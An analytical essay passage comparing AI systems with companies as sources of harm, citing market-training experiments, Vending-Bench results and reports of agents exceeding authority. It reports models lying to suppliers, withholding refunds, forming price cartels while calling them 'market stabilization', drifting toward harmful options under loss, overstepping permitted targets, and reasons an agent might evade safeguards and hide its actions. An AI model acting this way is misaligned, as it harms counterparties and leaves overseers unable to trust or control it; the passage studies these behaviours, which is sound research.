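The record of governments fits the view that danger grows with power. Governments' power over companies also partly explains why companies look safe, since no government would let an oil company keep a nuclear arsenal. Companies have always been subject to something more powerful, and a sufficiently capable AI might not be. But governments are poor evidence about indifference. Some of the worst wanted their victims dead, and others answer to voters, who can make them care about harm in a way that few shareholders make companies care.

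### How AI systems differ from companies

An AI system could be harder to check than a company in some ways and easier in others. Companies need people, who can refuse an order or tell outsiders about it. Brown & Williamson could replace Jeffrey Wigand, but he could still tell others what he had seen there. If an AI did the same work without staff, there would be no employee to refuse or speak out. But its operators can keep every message it writes, and often its written reasoning as well. Nobody outside the tobacco companies had comparable records until the 1990s. Such records help only if someone reads them and the written reasoning reflects what the system is doing.

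The law can fine a company, seize its property or imprison its managers. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether penalties could restrain a superintelligence that gave human welfare no weight. In his model, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. The AI does best by stealing the zinc and going unpunished, less well by buying it, and worst by stealing it and being punished, so it buys the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing.

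Suppose that buying is worth 5 to the AI, successful theft is worth 8, and a punished theft is worth −10. The AI will buy if the chance of punishment is above one in six, so it will steal if it can hide more than five thefts in six. Thompson's basic version assumes that the AI can't evade the penalty. That is generous, because the companies often responded to the threat of penalties by hiding what they had done.

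Thompson then considers what happens as people lose their defenses one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, it has a reason to take less from them. If there is no rival, a patient AI still leaves people enough to keep producing, because it can take more later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in people can't steal goods they haven't made yet, so it may do better to pay in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. All of this depends on the AI needing something people produce. If it could mine and refine zinc more cheaply with its own machines, people would have nothing to withhold.

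Speed makes AI more dangerous by leaving people less time to respond to harm. Leaded gasoline was on sale for about fifty years before American regulators began to remove it, which gave people time to measure the harm and reverse the policy. An AI system that did comparable damage in a month would leave much less time for either. But faster systems also let people run tests faster. Historians can't rerun DuPont's history under different conditions, but a researcher can watch an AI manage a business through a simulated year, change something, and run the year again.

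AI systems can also be copied. A company that wants a second chemist as good as its best one has to find and train that person, who may have scruples. Copies of a single AI would share its abilities and faults. If one copy was willing to conspire, the others might be too, while human conspirators can seldom be sure of each other. Copying would also make faults easier to fix widely. A reform at DuPont did not change 3M, but a developer that corrects a fault in a model can correct it in every copy.

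Consistency is harder to judge. The most alarming predictions are about an agent that always does whatever best serves one goal. Grace calls anything less consistent a "pseudo-agent", and points out that people, companies and all real machines are pseudo-agents. She imagines a series of thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on, a better one also controls the windows, and one that did whatever would best keep a room at 68 degrees would fund research and build a mining empire. Customers have little reason to want the last one. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who find surprising ways of helping the company, and Grace thinks buyers of AI may have the same preference.

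Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove its own inconsistencies, as a traveler might stop paying to drive in circles. Grace doubts that this would always work. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it noticed something wrong with its view of oranges and decided to value them the same as pears, its preferences would still be circular. So an AI could be more consistent than a company, whose managers and shareholders want different things, but greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will be.

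Language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, also learn from a large amount of human writing, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximizer began with one goal and no such background. Grace observes that an AI that has seen enough photographs draws convincing faces and almost never leaves out the nose. She thinks that if AI learned values as well as it learns faces, it might act on her values better than she does.

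However, developers want a very capable AI to do something harder than draw a typical face. When engineers search for the image that a face-recognizing program scores highest, the result can be something that isn't a face. An AI that searched for the actions that scored highest on its learned measure of human approval might go wrong in the same way, such as by tampering with whatever people use to check its work. Human writing also contains many examples of fraud and excuses for it. A model trained on this writing should be able to identify what people consider wrong, but it might still do it.

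### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when AI models learn from success in a market. They had two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task a model wrote two versions, and another AI, playing twenty different people, chose between them.

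El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the winning versions. In the second, it also learned to predict what the simulated audience thought of both versions. They then used a third AI to look for misconduct in texts about products, candidates and news stories that the models had not trained on. The table gives the share of texts it flagged before training and after the second kind of training.

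| Behavior | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

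Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. In another example, it raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Most of the increases are small. Llama misrepresented about three more products in every thousand, but its disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter. Populist rhetoric is also a doubtful measure of harm, because many candidates use it honestly.

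It is also unclear whether deception won the sales. With the simpler training, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, but it gained almost no sales. Llama won about 56 percent of its contests against its untrained version, and its misrepresentation rose by only 6 percent. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different kinds of training. The experiment shows that rewarding popularity can make a model somewhat less honest, but not how much honesty is lost for each extra sale.

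### Telling a model to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that profit is its primary goal and that only its final bank balance counts. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

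Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares recent models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), using their average balances from games that each model played alone.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
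| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Some of the lies required calculation. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts.

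The most profitable model didn't lie at all, so success in this game didn't require lying. That may be because selling snacks isn't harmful. An honest vending machine operator can still buy cheaply and sell at a fair price, but a cigarette company that told its customers everything would have lost many of them. The game therefore doesn't test the situation the tobacco and oil companies faced, where the product itself was harmful.

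Giving up cartels can't explain why Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, because the balances come from games with no competitors to collude with. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, which does suggest some tension between honesty and profit. Cartels also broke down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

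The clearest example of a model considering conduct it had already called unethical came in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game considered a pricing agreement with a rival and reasoned that it could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Bandura found the same kind of bland language in corporate documents. In further simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few games, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

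These results are modest but direct proof that a machine can state that an action is wrong and then take it for money, so the tobacco comparison isn't needed to establish that. But the models had a reason that no tobacco executive had. Fable 5 thought it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were simulated, and it was right that no real customer would lose anything. Giving no weight to an imaginary injury isn't indifference, so the evidence would be stronger if the model had believed the customers were real.

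Andon Labs has since tested models with real customers. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models each started five online businesses, such as a service for printing funeral programs at short notice. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that the rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds. All fifteen businesses lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it sold nothing. Three days is too short to judge a business, and the rules removed some of the easiest ways to misbehave. But the result suggests that a high score in a simulated market doesn't yet carry over to a real one.

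Businesses may be more dangerous when they are losing money. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran simulated companies, many of which went bankrupt. It found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent uses, and that the options available for recovering them were often harmful, including dealings on the dark web. Human owners near bankruptcy face a similar temptation, because limited liability means they have little left to lose. The experiment shows what agents may do when harmful options are available, but not how often a real business would make them available.

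### Goals people assign and goals a model learns

In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs chose the goal. A model that squeezes its suppliers for profit is roughly following its instructions, like an executive who follows Friedman's advice but ignores his ban on deception. Russell warns about this situation, which is the closest match to the corporate cases.

Many researchers worry more that training will leave a model with a goal nobody gave it. The corporate record offers very little evidence about this. El and Zou's experiment is somewhat more relevant, because training changed what the models did even when they were instructed to be truthful. But a few more false statements per thousand could come from a habit of style the models picked up from pitches that happened to win. To show that a model had acquired sales as a final goal, researchers would have to find it pursuing sales in new ways and in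 situations unlike its training.

Vending-Bench contains some evidence about learning. The models all had the same job and the same incentive, yet GPT-6 Sol lied and GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference must come largely from how OpenAI built and trained them, so a profit target alone doesn't determine how an AI will behave. Developers can influence the rest, but not reliably, since GPT-6 Sol came after Astra's clean record and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

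Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody has mentioned money. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In October 2026, however, OpenAI described agents that had overstepped their authority during routine tasks. It said this might be harmless over-persistence, with the agents trying too hard to finish the job, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

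Over-persistence would not require a secret goal. An agent that aims only to complete its task, and gives no weight to the limits around it, will treat a safeguard as another obstacle. A plain prohibition should stop an agent that has merely misread its instructions, but one that gives the limit no weight may look for a way around the prohibition too. It will also have a reason to hide what it did if it expects someone to interfere.
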